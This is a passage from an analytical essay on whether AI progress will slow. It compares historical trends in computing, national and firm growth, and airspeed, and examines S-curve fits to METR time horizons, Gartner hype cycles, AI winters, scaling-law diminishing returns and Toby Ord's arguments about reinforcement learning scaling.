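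**Computing since the 1940s.** The economist William Nordhaus compared 253 devices, beginning with adding machines, by how many standard calculations they could do per second. He measured them against a person with pencil and paper who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies them in 80. As tasks changed, he linked one set to the next, much as Epoch AI links benchmarks in the ECI. In *The Progress of Computing* (2001), he estimated that efficiency improved perhaps tenfold in the century before the Second World War, while computing power grew by 55 percent a year from 1940 to 2001. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), he again found a major break in the trend around the war.

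An analyst in 1950 could have called the previous ten years of progress in computing an anomaly and forecast a return to the historical rate. That forecast would have given a threefold improvement by 2001, but the actual improvement was about five-billion-fold. Growth continued as relays gave way to vacuum tubes, then transistors, then microprocessors, though nobody in 1950 could have known that each successor would arrive in time. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* argues that over long enough periods the relevant measures of computing improve faster than exponentially. If so, even a forecast of steady exponential growth would have been too low.

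**AI training compute.** OpenAI's 2018 analysis *AI and Compute* reports that the computing power used to train well-known AI systems rose 300,000-fold between AlexNet, an image recognizer from 2012, and AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself Go in 2017. It rose mainly because researchers kept finding ways to use more chips in parallel and were willing to pay for them.

OpenAI thought it would be a mistake to feel sure the trend would stop in the short term. It estimated that the largest training runs used hardware costing a few million dollars, while the world spent a trillion dollars a year on hardware, "so absolute limits remain far away". But going from $5 million to $1 trillion takes fewer than 18 doublings, or about five years at 3.4 months each. Cheaper chips would have added perhaps another year. In this case, simple arithmetic could have shown that the trend would have to slow by around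 2024.

Growth slowed well before that. Later estimates that cover more systems put the doubling time at 6.2 months from 2012 to mid-2021. That implies about 17 doublings in nearly nine years, fewer than the 18 that OpenAI counted in the first five. Part of this slowdown was real, and part was regression to the mean of the kind Galton found, because OpenAI's series ends with a system that used an exceptional amount of compute for its time. Growth was still about four times as fast as before 2012.

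Using less computing power for training also didn't have to produce a weaker model. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less computing power than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* explains that the company, under pressure from competitors, focused on further training of a smaller model.

Fast growth ended in four of the five cases, but growth never settled at its earlier rate. Airspeed, clock speed and sequencing all slowed to below their earlier rates, while AI training compute stayed well above its earlier rate. These cases count against forecasts that AI progress must return to its historical rate. The causes of the slowdowns (heat, money, a one-time switch) were often visible beforehand, and they were a better guide to what came next than the old rate was.

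### Countries that grew fast

The best evidence for a return to ordinary rates comes from economic growth. *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean* (Pritchett and Summers, 2014) compared countries' growth in income per head in one decade with their growth in the next, for up to 142 countries. The coefficient linking the two decades would be near 1 if fast growers stayed fast, but it was between 0.2 and 0.4 for every pair of consecutive decades since 1950. It was lower for decades further apart, and growth in the 1970s had no relation to growth in the 2000s.

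They also listed every spell since 1950 in which a country's income per head grew by more than 6 percent a year. There were 28, with a median length of nine years, though their method excluded spells shorter than eight. Seven were still going when the data ended. Of the 21 that had finished, 19 ended in a slowdown, and median growth afterwards was 2.1 percent, about the world average. Brazil grew by 5.2 percent a year from 1967 to 1980, slightly too slow to make the list, and then hardly grew for 22 years.

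Extrapolation does work for some countries. Extending Denmark's growth rate from around 1900 would have predicted its 2010 income to within 2 percent. Pritchett and Summers point out that Denmark had been growing at close to the average rate, so extending its trend gave about the same prediction as expecting a return to the average.

*Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean* focused on China, where income per head had grown by 9.7 percent a year in the 2000s. The paper could not identify a cause or date for a slowdown, but expected one mainly because slowing down "is what rapid growth does". Its regression, which also allowed for poor countries catching up, predicted growth of 5.0 percent a year for 2013 to 2023. Actual growth was 5.7 percent a year, calculated from the World Bank series in FRED's *Constant GDP per capita for China*. That is much closer to the forecast than to the old trend,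 but still nearly three times the world average to which fast growers typically fell.

China's growth has slowed over more than a decade, without the sudden stop that Pritchett and Summers thought likely enough to plan for. The International Monetary Fund had forecast that China would grow 6.5 percent a year from 2014 to 2018. Pritchett and Summers thought this assumed too much persistence, but China grew 6.4 percent a year. Growth averaged 5.0 percent over the next five years. Xinhua's *China's GDP expands 4.5 pct year on year in Q3* (2026) reported that total output grew 4.6 percent in the first nine months of the year.

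The model of the growth rate also shows that reversion can look very strong from one decade to the next even when it is quite mild from one year to the next. If 80% of the gap remained after each year (f = 0.8), the correlation between one decade's average growth and the next would be 0.29, close to what Pritchett and Summers found. For countries with above-average growth, they estimated a higher coefficient of 0.44, which corresponds to f of about 0.87. At those values of f, half the gap closes in three to five years.

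### Fast-growing firms and damped trends

Companies show the same pattern more strongly. Chan, Karceski and Lakonishok (2003), in *The Level and Persistence of Growth Rates*, studied American companies over nearly half a century. They found that long-run profit growth persisted no more than it would by luck, which alone would let one company in 32 beat the median five years running. Sales growth was somewhat more persistent. Stock analysts' growth forecasts were too optimistic and added little predictive power.

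Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has been an exception. Its annualized revenue rose from about $100 million at the end of 2023 to about $1 billion a year later and about $9 billion at the end of 2025. After the first jump, a forecast using the base rate for companies would have been far too low. But revenue can't keep growing at that pace for long. Three more years of tenfold growth after 2025 would bring it to $9 trillion, more than a quarter of the output of the United States.

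People who forecast sales or demand for a living often build a slowdown into their methods. Gardner and McKenzie (1985), in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*, proposed a damped trend, in which the expected growth shrinks by a constant factor φ each period. The forecast for h periods ahead is

present level + present trend × (φ + φ² + … + φʰ)

With φ at 1, the forecast is a straight line. If time horizons are now doubling three times a year and φ is 0.9, the forecast is 2.7 doublings in the first year, 2.4 in the second and 11 over five years, compared with 15 on a straight line. Gardner and McKenzie tested damped trends on 1,001 series from an earlier forecasting competition and found them more accurate than straight trends, particularly at longer range. In the M4 competition of 2018, which used 100,000 series, the average error was about 12.7 percent for damped trends and 13.8 percent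 for straight ones.

That advantage is consistent but small, and it partly reflects noise. The usual methods estimate a trend largely from the latest observations, so a chance run of good months looks like growth, and damping corrects for that. Most of the competition series come from business and economics, and the forecasts for yearly series went only six years ahead. A damped trend also eventually flattens out completely. Damping is a sensible hedge against overconfidence, but it isn't evidence that growth returns to some earlier positive rate.

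### Which comparison suits AI?

Fast growth is more likely to last in a technology than in a country. Pritchett and Summers found that nearly all the variation in growth comes from changes within countries over time, so a fast-growing country is mostly an ordinary country in a good decade. Technologies, however, have different long-run rates of improvement. In Farmer and Lafond's data, transistor costs fell by almost 40 percent a year over 38 years, while the cost of milk fell by 2 percent a year over 79 years. It would have been a mistake to expect the fall in transistor costs to slow to milk's rate, even though it looked unusual.

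Measures of what AI models can do, and of the computing power needed to do it, seem to belong with the technologies. If so, the relevant average is AI's own past growth rate, and comparisons with the world economy or Moore's law are weak evidence. Spending on AI is more like the growth of a firm. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of the institute's recent findings, reports that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, while the world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. Companies' spending can grow faster than the supply of chips only if they take a larger share of the chips or pay more for them. A forecaster could reasonably expect growth to revert strongly in spending and much less in the methods and hardware it buys.

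Survivorship distorts these comparisons in different directions. It hardly affects the countries, because a country with a terrible decade stays in the statistics. The cost records are biased towards trends that persisted, since people tend to keep long records of products that succeeded. Failed firms drop out of company data, so fast-growing firms look more durable than they are as a group. AI is under discussion because it has grown so fast, and that kind of selection exaggerates a measured rate. Choosing a measure after the event can also distort the comparison. Airspeed is a famous example of a stalled trend partly because people remember that the speed record stopped rising, and pay less attention to the cost of a plane ticket.

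The comparisons can be put on one scale by starting again from a doubling time of four months and a long-run average of seven.

| Assumed behaviour of the growth rate | Doubling time in the second year | Growth over two years |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate return to the average | 7.0 months | 11-fold |
| Like technology costs: 45 percent of the gap survives one year, then none | 7.0 months | 16-fold |
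| Damped trend, φ = 0.9 | 4.9 months | 35-fold |
| Like countries, f = 0.8 | 4.7 months | 39-fold |
| No slowdown | 4.0 months | 64-fold |

Technology costs imply a quicker slowdown than countries' growth rates, which fall back to a low average but do so slowly. In Farmer and Lafond's model, each technology permanently keeps its own average rate of improvement, and a year that departs from it is mostly luck that doesn't recur. If the AI speed-up since 2024 is luck of that kind, their evidence suggests that the doubling time will promptly return to about seven months, without the extra gains being lost.

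The calculation depends on the average staying constant. Farmer and Lafond's data contain breaks in the trend, and they concluded only that these are too small and too rare to make forecasting useless across 53 technologies. For a single technology, a break can matter more than everything else. An analyst in 1955 who averaged the first 15 years of fast computing with the century before them would have had plenty of data but would still have made a forecast that was far too low.

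## Do S-curves and hype cycles show that a slowdown is near?

Growth that uses up something limited often follows an S-curve. An epidemic grows exponentially at first, because almost everyone an infected person meets can still catch the disease, and slows as fewer people remain who can catch it. Many people who expect AI progress to slow correctly argue that every exponential eventually becomes an S-curve, but the formula for the curve shows why this rarely helps anyone predict when growth will slow.

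### How an S-curve hides its ceiling

The most common S-curve is the logistic curve:

y(t) = K/(1 + e^(−r(t − t0)))

Here K is the ceiling, r is the initial growth rate, and t0 is the inflection point, where the curve reaches half the ceiling. Long before t0, the curve is almost the same as the exponential K × e^(r(t − t0)).

To see how far apart the two are, write x for e^(r(t − t0)). The exponential is then Kx and the logistic curve is Kx/(1 + x), so the logistic curve falls short of the exponential by the fraction

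1 − 1/(1 + x) = x/(1 + x) = y/K

The proportional shortfall therefore equals the share of the ceiling already reached. The growth rate falls by the same share, to r(1 − y/K). The table shows this for a quantity that starts out doubling every four months.

| Share of the ceiling reached | Shortfall from the exponential | Doubling time at that moment | Time to the inflection point |
|---|---|---|---|
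| 1% | 1% | 4.0 months | 27 months |
| 10% | 10% | 4.4 months | 13 months |
| 25% | 25% | 5.3 months | 6 months |
| 50% | 50% | 8 months | 0 |
| 80% | 80% | 20 months | 8 months ago |

METR (2026) explains that the error bars on time horizons have historically been about a factor of two in each direction. A 10 percent gap is too small to see in such data, and the logistic curve doesn't fall a factor of two below the exponential until the inflection point. Using many models averages out some of the error, and comparisons between models are a little more precise than the individual horizon estimates. But a forecaster has to estimate the growth rate r from the same data, and a slightly lower estimate can hide most of a small gap.

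Forecasters can't locate an S-curve's ceiling from early data. When one curve has reached 10 percent of its ceiling, a second curve with the same early growth and a ceiling ten times as high is only about 10 percent higher than the first.

However, uncertainty about the ceiling affects the date of the inflection point less than one might expect. Raising the ceiling tenfold delays that point by 3.3 doublings, or about 13 months at four months per doubling. Even a ceiling a thousand times the present level would be only about 40 months away. So only an enormously high ceiling would give much reason to expect the trend to last.

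Other S-curves are even less informative. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) describes a family of curves that grow exactly exponentially until they reach half their ceiling, and then slow. Even with perfect measurements of the first half, a forecaster could not tell where such a curve would level off.

### Why fitted curves tend to bend at the present

A computer will still fit an S-curve to early data and estimate a ceiling. Sandberg and colleagues simulated an epidemic and refitted a logistic curve as cases came in. Before the real inflection point, the estimated one stayed close to the date of each forecast. Early estimates of the ceiling also tend towards twice the level at the time of the forecast. The researchers suggest treating a ceiling estimated before the inflection point as a lower bound, at least when growth slows gradually.

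The review article *Forecasting* (2020) describes the same bias. With any program, the fitted curve flattens "as early and as low" as the procedure allows, and noisier data make the bias worse.

Forecasts of oil production show how long such errors can last. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that US production would peak around 1970, which it did, and that world production would peak between 1985 and 2000. World production kept rising, and more and more papers predicted an imminent peak. Knowing that oil is finite didn't make it easier to predict when production would peak. Errors in Covid forecasts became clear much sooner. A peer-reviewed paper from July 2020 predicted a peak that October and a worldwide total of about 14 million infections. By September 2021, the count was at least ten times as high.

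Knowing more about the process behind an S-curve helps more in estimating its ceiling than using a better method to fit the curve. Sandberg and colleagues estimated the ceiling of a curve 500 times, each time from five noisy points before the inflection point. The true ceiling was 1, and the estimates averaged 0.88 when the growth rate was unknown and 1.04 when it was known. The size of the population limits how many people a disease can infect, but nobody has an equivalent figure for AI capability.

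### An S-curve fitted to time horizons

Ge, Bastani and Bastani's *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, the University of Pennsylvania preprint that the think tank FAI dismissed, came out in February 2026. It fitted a logistic curve to the horizons of the 15 models that METR had counted as state of the art, from GPT-2 (February 2019) to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025). METR had said that a logistic fit would put the inflection point far in the future, but Ge and colleagues found that it had already passed, on 6 June 2025.

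A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, so that inflection date and METR's time horizons together imply a ceiling of about 3.4 hours. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had already reached 2.7 hours.

They also proposed a model with two S-curves:

horizon = c × base × (1 + d × reasoning)

The base part covers pretraining and other training that doesn't involve reasoning. The reasoning part applies only to models trained to reason, and c and d are constants. Both parts follow S-curves over time. In this account, gains in the base part were flattening when reasoning models arrived and kept the total rising. The fitted inflection points were 21 November 2024 for the base part and 6 June 2026 for the reasoning part. The combined model forecasts nearly the same horizons as METR's exponential until about July 2026, and then levels off.

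A theorem supports the general idea. It multiplies k logistic curves whose inflection points are evenly spaced, a distance α apart. Before the first inflection point, the product grows like e^(kx), where x is time. Between the first and the last it behaves roughly like

exp(−(α/2)(k − x/α)²)

and after the last it stays between a quarter of its ceiling and the ceiling. The growth rate in the middle stretch is k − x/α, so it falls steadily from k to zero as one technology after another matures.

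The theorem therefore doesn't produce the pattern in METR's data, where growth sped up in 2024. A speedup requires a new technology, and the two-part model adds one by having reasoning start to contribute with the first reasoning models. The eventual plateau also follows from fixing the number of technologies at k in advance. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the forecast depends on whether another breakthrough as large as reasoning arrives, and they write that only knowledge of the field can answer that.

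### Why the S-curve fitted so well

Ge and colleagues compared five curves by mean squared error, the average squared gap between a curve and METR's horizons. The square root of that average gives a typical error in minutes.

| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Single S-curve | 27 | 5 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, both S-curves | 204 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 minutes |
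| Base and reasoning, both flexible curves (splines) | 512 | 23 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, both exponential | 2,875 | 54 minutes |

The single S-curve has clearly the lowest error, but it is also the only curve fitted by minimizing this error. METR fitted its exponential to the logarithms of the horizons, and Ge and colleagues fitted the two-part models to AI models' successes and failures on individual tasks. The model with two exponentials (last row) becomes METR's exponential when its reasoning part is set to almost nothing, so it could have matched METR's error of 340. Its error is more than eight times as large because it was fitted to the task results instead of by minimizing this error.

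Measuring errors in raw minutes also means that the last few models determine the result. If a curve puts GPT-2's horizon at 20 seconds instead of two, it is off by a factor of ten, but the error is only 0.3 minutes and adds 0.09 to the sum of squared errors. A 10 percent error on GPT-5's 137 minutes adds 188, about 2,000 times as much. On a logarithmic scale, the GPT-2 error counts almost 600 times as much as the GPT-5 error.

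As a result, the single S-curve could fit the early models badly with almost no penalty. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 3.4 hours and an inflection point in June 2025 gives GPT-4 a horizon of about 20 seconds, although METR measured several minutes. For GPT-2 it gives a small fraction of a millisecond. The curve really describes only the models released since late 2024, whose horizons rose by fairly even amounts when measured in minutes. Seven or eight points that rise this evenly can't establish a ceiling.

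Using a logarithmic scale doesn't prove that growth is exponential, though. A statistical reanalysis, *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four shapes to the more recent models, measuring ability on a scale where steady doubling is a straight line. A straight line, two accelerating curves and an S-curve all fitted about equally well. The straight line reached a horizon of one month in September 2028 and the accelerating curves up to ten months earlier, but the S-curve almost never reached it.

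That supports the more modest of Ge and colleagues' claims. They say that continued exponential growth is plausible, and that they aim to show how fragile forecasts of it are, not to offer a rigorous forecast of their own. They also list the weaknesses of their comparison, including the mismatched methods and the lack of any test on new data. Elsewhere they make the stronger claim that the data do not support exponential growth. The version for the machine-learning conference ICML, *Position*, keeps the modest aim, but its title is firmer, ending "AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially".

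### What newer models scored

The single S-curve failed within two weeks. On 20 February METR published a time-horizon estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out a few days before the preprint. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts that time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

METR had since changed its tasks, which explains part of the difference. GPT-5's horizon rose from 137 to 214 minutes when METR measured it on the new set. Raising the implied ceiling in proportion brings it to about 5.3 hours, at the bottom of the interval for Opus 4.6. But results on individual tasks are evidence against even that ceiling. Cotra reports that Opus 4.6 solved, at least some of the time, 14 of the set's 19 software tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours.

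In December, before the preprint appeared, METR had published a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which isn't among the 15 models. That estimate gave reason to doubt the curve but was too uncertain to refute it, since its interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours.

The two-part model is harder to judge. Extending METR's long-run trend from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max gives a time horizon of nearly six hours in early July 2026, or about nine hours on the new tasks, and the two-part forecast was close to that trend until then. Opus 4.6 was ahead of both the trend and the forecast in February. The model's more interesting prediction is a plateau from the second half of 2026. The time horizon is no longer a good test of this, because METR's tasks are too short for the newest models. The title of the November update by Kinniment and colleagues describes capabilities relevant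 to AI research as "improving rapidly", which doesn't suggest a plateau.

### S-curves in benchmark scores

Scores on individual benchmarks follow S-curves. The blog post *Large language models are not improving exponentially* makes this point against Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who had drawn exponential curves through four sets of scores. His curve for GDPval, a benchmark that compares AI with human experts on professional tasks, would have passed 100 percent in April 2026, which is impossible. Logistic curves fit such scores better, and the post concludes that improvement in AI is itself slowing.

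That last step doesn't follow, because scores on a fixed test trace an S-curve even when ability rises steadily. In the standard model of test scores, the chance of a right answer is a logistic function of ability minus difficulty. If ability starts two units below a test's difficulty and rises by two units at a time, the score goes from 12 percent to 50, 88 and 98. The last gain is much smaller than the first two, although ability rose by the same amount each time.

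A curve's shape depends on the vertical axis in other cases too. The ECI has risen in a nearly straight line while time horizons have curved sharply upwards, and *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that the two charts show essentially the same progress.

### Alexander's reply and the chain of S-curves

The blogger Scott Alexander answered the S-curve argument in May 2026 with *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*. He accepts that every exponential ends, and gives the airspeed record as an example, but he objects that forecasters keep placing the bend at the moment they make the forecast.

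He gives three examples. For some countries, the United Nations repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates would level off, but they kept falling. The annual *World Energy Outlook* repeatedly predicted that growth in solar power would level off, and it didn't. The third is the curve by Ge and colleagues.

Alexander picked these cases because the forecasts failed, so we can't use them to estimate how often such forecasts fail. One could also easily list people who extended a trend just before it broke. But his examples do show large, well-informed institutions making forecasts with the same bias that Sandberg and colleagues found in simulations.

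He also asks anyone who predicts that AI will plateau below some worrying level to explain what produces the trend, including the growth of data centres and the speed of algorithmic progress, and where existing models of it go wrong. For those without such an explanation, he proposes defaulting to Lindy's law, a rule based on how long a trend has already lasted. The two-part model by Ge and colleagues partly provides such an explanation, since it specifies the two sources of progress and when each runs down.

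Those who expect the trend to continue often say that AI progress is a chain of S-curves, in which a new method takes over as the old one flattens. This describes the past reasonably well, but it works as a forecast only if new methods keep arriving in time. Suppose each method raises horizons 16-fold, which is four doublings. To keep horizons doubling every four months, a new method has to arrive every 16 months. If one arrives only every 32 months, horizons double every eight months on average, with long flat stretches between gains.

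A late improvement matters less when progress comes from many small ones. If the same four doublings came from 40 small, independent improvements, nobody would notice that one was late. Ge and colleagues treat recent progress as two large steps, which would make a pause likely, but they grant that each step could be split into better data, better training methods and changes in model design. The companies keep most of this work secret, so outsiders can't tell how many separate improvements went into a new model.

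In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Alexander argues that any pause in progress would be short. As long as making models larger works, the leading companies have little reason to gamble on a different approach, so untested proposals pile up. If scaling stopped working, he expects there would be a few months of confusion while the companies tried these proposals, and then progress would resume.

The companies would certainly look hard for a replacement, but ideas that nobody has tested at scale may not work, and "a few months" is a guess. The main precedent is reasoning models. OpenAI released the first one in September 2024, about two months before the inflection point that Ge and colleagues estimate for base models. That new method arrived in time, but one case is weak evidence that the next one will. When the airspeed record stopped rising, aircraft engineers also had faster designs, but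 nobody would pay for them.

### What the hype cycle measures

The consultancy Gartner introduced its hype cycle in 1995. The chart plots expectations of a new technology over time. They rise after a trigger to a "peak of inflated expectations", fall into a "trough of disillusionment" and then climb more gently to a plateau, where people use the technology productively. The chart doesn't show what the technology can do, so a technology can fall into the trough while improving faster than ever.

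This seems to have happened with generative AI. Gartner placed it at the peak in 2023 and described it as entering the trough in 2025. METR's time horizon estimates rose from 3.5 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 to about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 six months later.

The hype cycle isn't very reliable as a description of expectations either. In *Scrutinizing Gartner's Hype Cycle Approach*, Steinert and Leifer (2010) criticized the curve for combining two different things, a burst of enthusiasm and the gradual maturing of a technology. They also found that the technologies Gartner tracked often didn't follow the curve.

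*8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (Mullany, 2016) reviewed the more than 200 technologies on Gartner's yearly charts. Only a handful, including cloud computing and 3D printing, appeared early and then followed the cycle even roughly. Many appeared for only one year. *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (The Economist, 2024) estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go through the whole sequence from excitement to despondency to wide use. Of the technologies that fell into the trough, about six in ten never came out.

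Enthusiasm about AI doesn't make a trough inevitable, since many technologies spread without one. A trough wouldn't guarantee a recovery either, although optimists sometimes cite the hype cycle as if it did.

### What the AI winters show

AI research has been through two long periods of disappointment, known as AI winters. The first began around 1974, after the mathematician James Lighthill criticized the field in a report for the British government for failing to deliver on its promises. The government withdrew support from most AI research, and American military funders became more demanding at about the same time. The second began around 1987, when the market for specialized AI computers collapsed. Companies were also finding that expert systems, programs built from thousands of hand-written rules, cost too much to maintain.

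Funding and jobs in AI clearly fell during both winters, but a chart of computer chess strength barely shows either one. Computers kept improving at chess. The program Belle reached master level in 1983, and IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Chess programs gained from faster processors, which the wider computer industry paid for even when enthusiasm for AI was low. OpenAI estimated that the computing power used to train AI doubled about every two years between 1959 and 2012, a period that includes both winters. During the second winter, researchers also developed several methods that later became important, including neural networks that read handwritten digits on cheques.

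Some lines of work did stall. Expert systems never regained their earlier importance, and early attempts at machine translation and general problem-solving had run into difficulties that the computers of the time couldn't overcome. In these cases the disappointment was mostly a reaction to slow progress. The AI winters are therefore good evidence that a whole approach to AI can stall for a decade, but weak evidence that disappointment by itself stops progress.

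### From mood to money

Disappointment could slow AI by reducing investment. If investors lose confidence, AI companies can raise less money, so they buy fewer chips, run fewer experiments and employ fewer researchers. This matters more than in the 1980s because the leading models now depend on computers that companies build specifically for AI. A chess programmer in 1990 could wait for the next generation of ordinary processors, but nobody would build a data centre for training frontier models if AI funding ran out.

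The effect would take time to appear. Companies would keep the chips they have and would probably finish many of the data centres under construction. According to Epoch AI, the world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, so a stock of 100 units became 260 through purchases of 160. If purchases then fell by half, to 80 units, the stock would still grow to 340, minus any chips that wore out. Growth in capacity would drop from 160 percent a year to about 31 percent. That would be a severe slowdown in one of the main inputs to AI progress, but researchers would still have more computing power than at the height of the boom.

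Bad press, falling share prices and disappointed customers slow AI progress only to the extent that they reduce spending on chips and data centres. A change of mood is therefore a reason to check whether that spending is falling. Spending could also fall without any change of mood, if each further gain in capability cost more than it was worth.

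## Do diminishing returns mean that progress must slow?

Each further gain in AI capability tends to take more input than the last. *Research Progress in AI is Continuous and Slowly Diminishing*, an essay on the blog From the New World, argues that useful discoveries have become harder to find in every research field so far, so AI should be no exception. This is plausible, but it concerns returns per unit of input, meaning how much progress an extra chip, dollar or researcher produces. Those returns can fall for decades without slowing yearly progress, as long as people keep adding enough input.

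### The scaling law for loss

In 2020, researchers at OpenAI published a set of scaling laws, fitted formulas that relate a model's loss to the computing power, data and size used to train it. The one for computing power is

L = k × C^(−0.05)

where L is the pretraining loss, C is the compute and k is a constant. Doubling the compute cuts the loss by only 3.4 percent. Halving the loss takes a factor of 2^(1/0.05), or 2^20, which is about a million.

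*The Scaling Paradox* (2025), an essay by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord for the research group Forethought, centers on this arithmetic. If accuracy is defined as one divided by the loss, the compute required grows as the 20th power of accuracy. Computer scientists would rarely call a problem tractable if the resources it required grew that steeply. Ord grants that the scaling laws are impressively smooth, but he thinks they show that scaling is predictable, not efficient.

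The figure of a million depends on the formula, though. No model can predict text perfectly, because the writer could often have written something else, so the loss has a floor above zero. The 2020 formula leaves out this floor. Later formulas subtract it, and the loss that remains, called the reducible loss, falls faster. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found an exponent of 0.093 for small models in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, and they cite 0.154 from DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study, which used different data. Halving the reducible loss takes about 1,700 times the compute at 0.093 and 90 times at 0.154, so returns diminish steeply even with the larger exponent. Ord thinks the Chinchilla results make matters worse, because the total loss falls more slowly than a power law would predict.

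### Why the yearly pace can hold steady

Suppose that compute grows by a factor g every year. After t years the loss is

L = L₀ × g^(−0.05t)

so it falls by the same percentage each year, although each year's compute is g times the last. Ord uses Epoch AI's estimates that training compute was growing fourfold a year, while better methods cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of three. Effective compute, which combines the two, was therefore growing 12-fold a year. At that pace the loss falls by about 12 percent a year and halves every five and a half years. Every chip buys less than the one before, and the yearly improvement stays the same.

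Ord accepts this, and thinks AI progress is impressive for the time it has taken, even if not for the resources it has used. Early believers in scaling, such as Sutskever and Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, were impressed because training was still cheap. Companies could afford to spend thousands of times more, and a system able to do much of the world's work would be worth the expense.

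Loss is also a poor guide to how useful a model is. By Ord's figures, training GPT-4 took about 5,000 times as much compute as training GPT-2. Under the 2020 formula, that increase lowers loss by 35 percent, yet the time horizon rose about a hundredfold, although better methods and further training also contributed to the rise. Much of the loss on ordinary text may come from words that nobody could predict. If so, a small fall in average loss can accompany a large fall in the mistakes that make a model fail a task.

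Reinforcement learning (RL) further weakens the connection between pretraining loss and capability. The Chinese technology site 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), describes the charts that Kaplan published in December 2026. GPT-4.5 had a lower pretraining loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902), but o3 scored higher on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI (149 against 137).

Income can also grow faster than any technical score. If a slightly better model wins a much larger market, its profits can pay for a training run several times the size of the last one. Ord accepts that this could continue until something other than money, such as power or chip supply, limits it.

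### What kept Moore's law going

Computer chips are the best-documented case of steady progress despite diminishing returns. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compared the growth of several technologies with the number of people working on them. Doubling the density of chips every two years now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Bloom's team estimated that research productivity in the semiconductor industry falls by about 6.8 percent a year, according to The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017).

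Both sides of the dispute over AI can use this result. Ideas got much harder to find, but chip density kept doubling on schedule for about four decades because the industry increased its research effort by about 7 percent a year. Someone who measured the falling research productivity in 1980 and predicted an early end to Moore's law would have been wrong.

We can also estimate what would have happened if the industry had stopped hiring. Assume that ideas get harder to find as chips advance, and not simply as the years pass. With a constant number of researchers, the growth rate after t years would be

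starting rate / (1 + 0.068t)

The growth rate of chip density would halve after about 15 years and fall to a quarter after 44, when density would double every eight years instead of every two. This slowdown would be serious but gradual, with no point at which progress stops.

The precedent offers only limited reassurance about AI, because AI's inputs have to grow much faster. An industry can raise its research staff by 7 percent a year for a long time. At fourfold growth a year, an AI company's compute rises 18-fold in about two years, while the chip industry's research staff took four decades to grow that much.

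Some economists dispute that chip research became less productive. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a commentary on the paper, questions treating exponential growth as the normal case. By its count, density has doubled 25 times since the early 1970s, so the next doubling adds about 32 million times as much density as the first. If that doubling takes 25 times as many researchers, each of them adds over a million times as much density as each researcher behind the first doubling did.

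AI has the same problem, and it is worse because AI capabilities can't be counted the way transistors can. The ECI and time horizons give differently shaped curves for much the same progress, so whether AI research shows diminishing returns depends partly on the measure. The compute needed to double the time horizon again is a more useful measure, because somebody has to pay for it.

### Is reinforcement learning nearly used up?

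Ord's argument about pretraining leaves the date of a slowdown open, but his later argument about RL is more specific. Developers can improve a reasoning model by giving it more RL training or by letting it work for longer on each problem (inference scaling). Ord compared these two methods in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (November 2025), using charts that OpenAI had published for o1.

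The charts show scores on AIME, a difficult mathematics contest for high-school students. Raising the score from 20 to 80 percent took about 100 times as much inference compute. The curve for RL training was half as steep on a logarithmic scale, so the same gain would take twice as many factors of ten, or 10,000 times as much RL compute. A later OpenAI chart fits this estimate, with the score rising from about 26 to 88 percent as RL compute grew 10,000-fold.

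Ord then asked how much more RL compute would match one step in the GPT series, where each model took about 100 times the pretraining compute of the last. Earlier studies had found that 100 times the training compute is worth about 1,000 times the inference compute. Doubling the number of factors of ten, as before, takes it from three to six, or a million times the RL compute, which Ord calls an educated guess.

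Increasing RL was still cheap at first, because companies started with so little of it. If a model's RL training costs 1 percent as much as its pretraining, ten times as much RL raises the total cost by only 9 percent. If the two cost the same, ten times as much RL raises the total 5.5-fold. A chart from xAI suggested that its Grok 4 had reached that point in July 2025. Ord expected one or two more jumps in reasoning ability from increasing RL 10-fold or 100-fold, after which gains from RL would no longer be cheap.

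This is a much better argument for a slowdown than the claim that all curves bend, because it rests on a specific resource and a rough estimate of when that resource will run short. The situation resembles the switch to new sequencing machines, which laboratories could make only once. But the argument has three weak points.

Ord's curves show what happens when a company applies roughly the same method with more compute. A method that gets the same result with a tenth of the RL compute is as useful as having ten times as many chips. Companies therefore have a strong incentive to look for such methods, but the curves can't show how often they will find them.

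Companies can also shift effort back to pretraining, which Ord described as having stalled. Anthropic's figures, as 机器之心 reports them, suggested a stall for a while, with a loss of 0.279 for three Claude Sonnet models in a row between June 2024 and February 2025. But the loss fell to 0.250 by April 2026 and to 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November. If the best use of an extra chip changes every year or two, overall progress need not slow when one use is exhausted.

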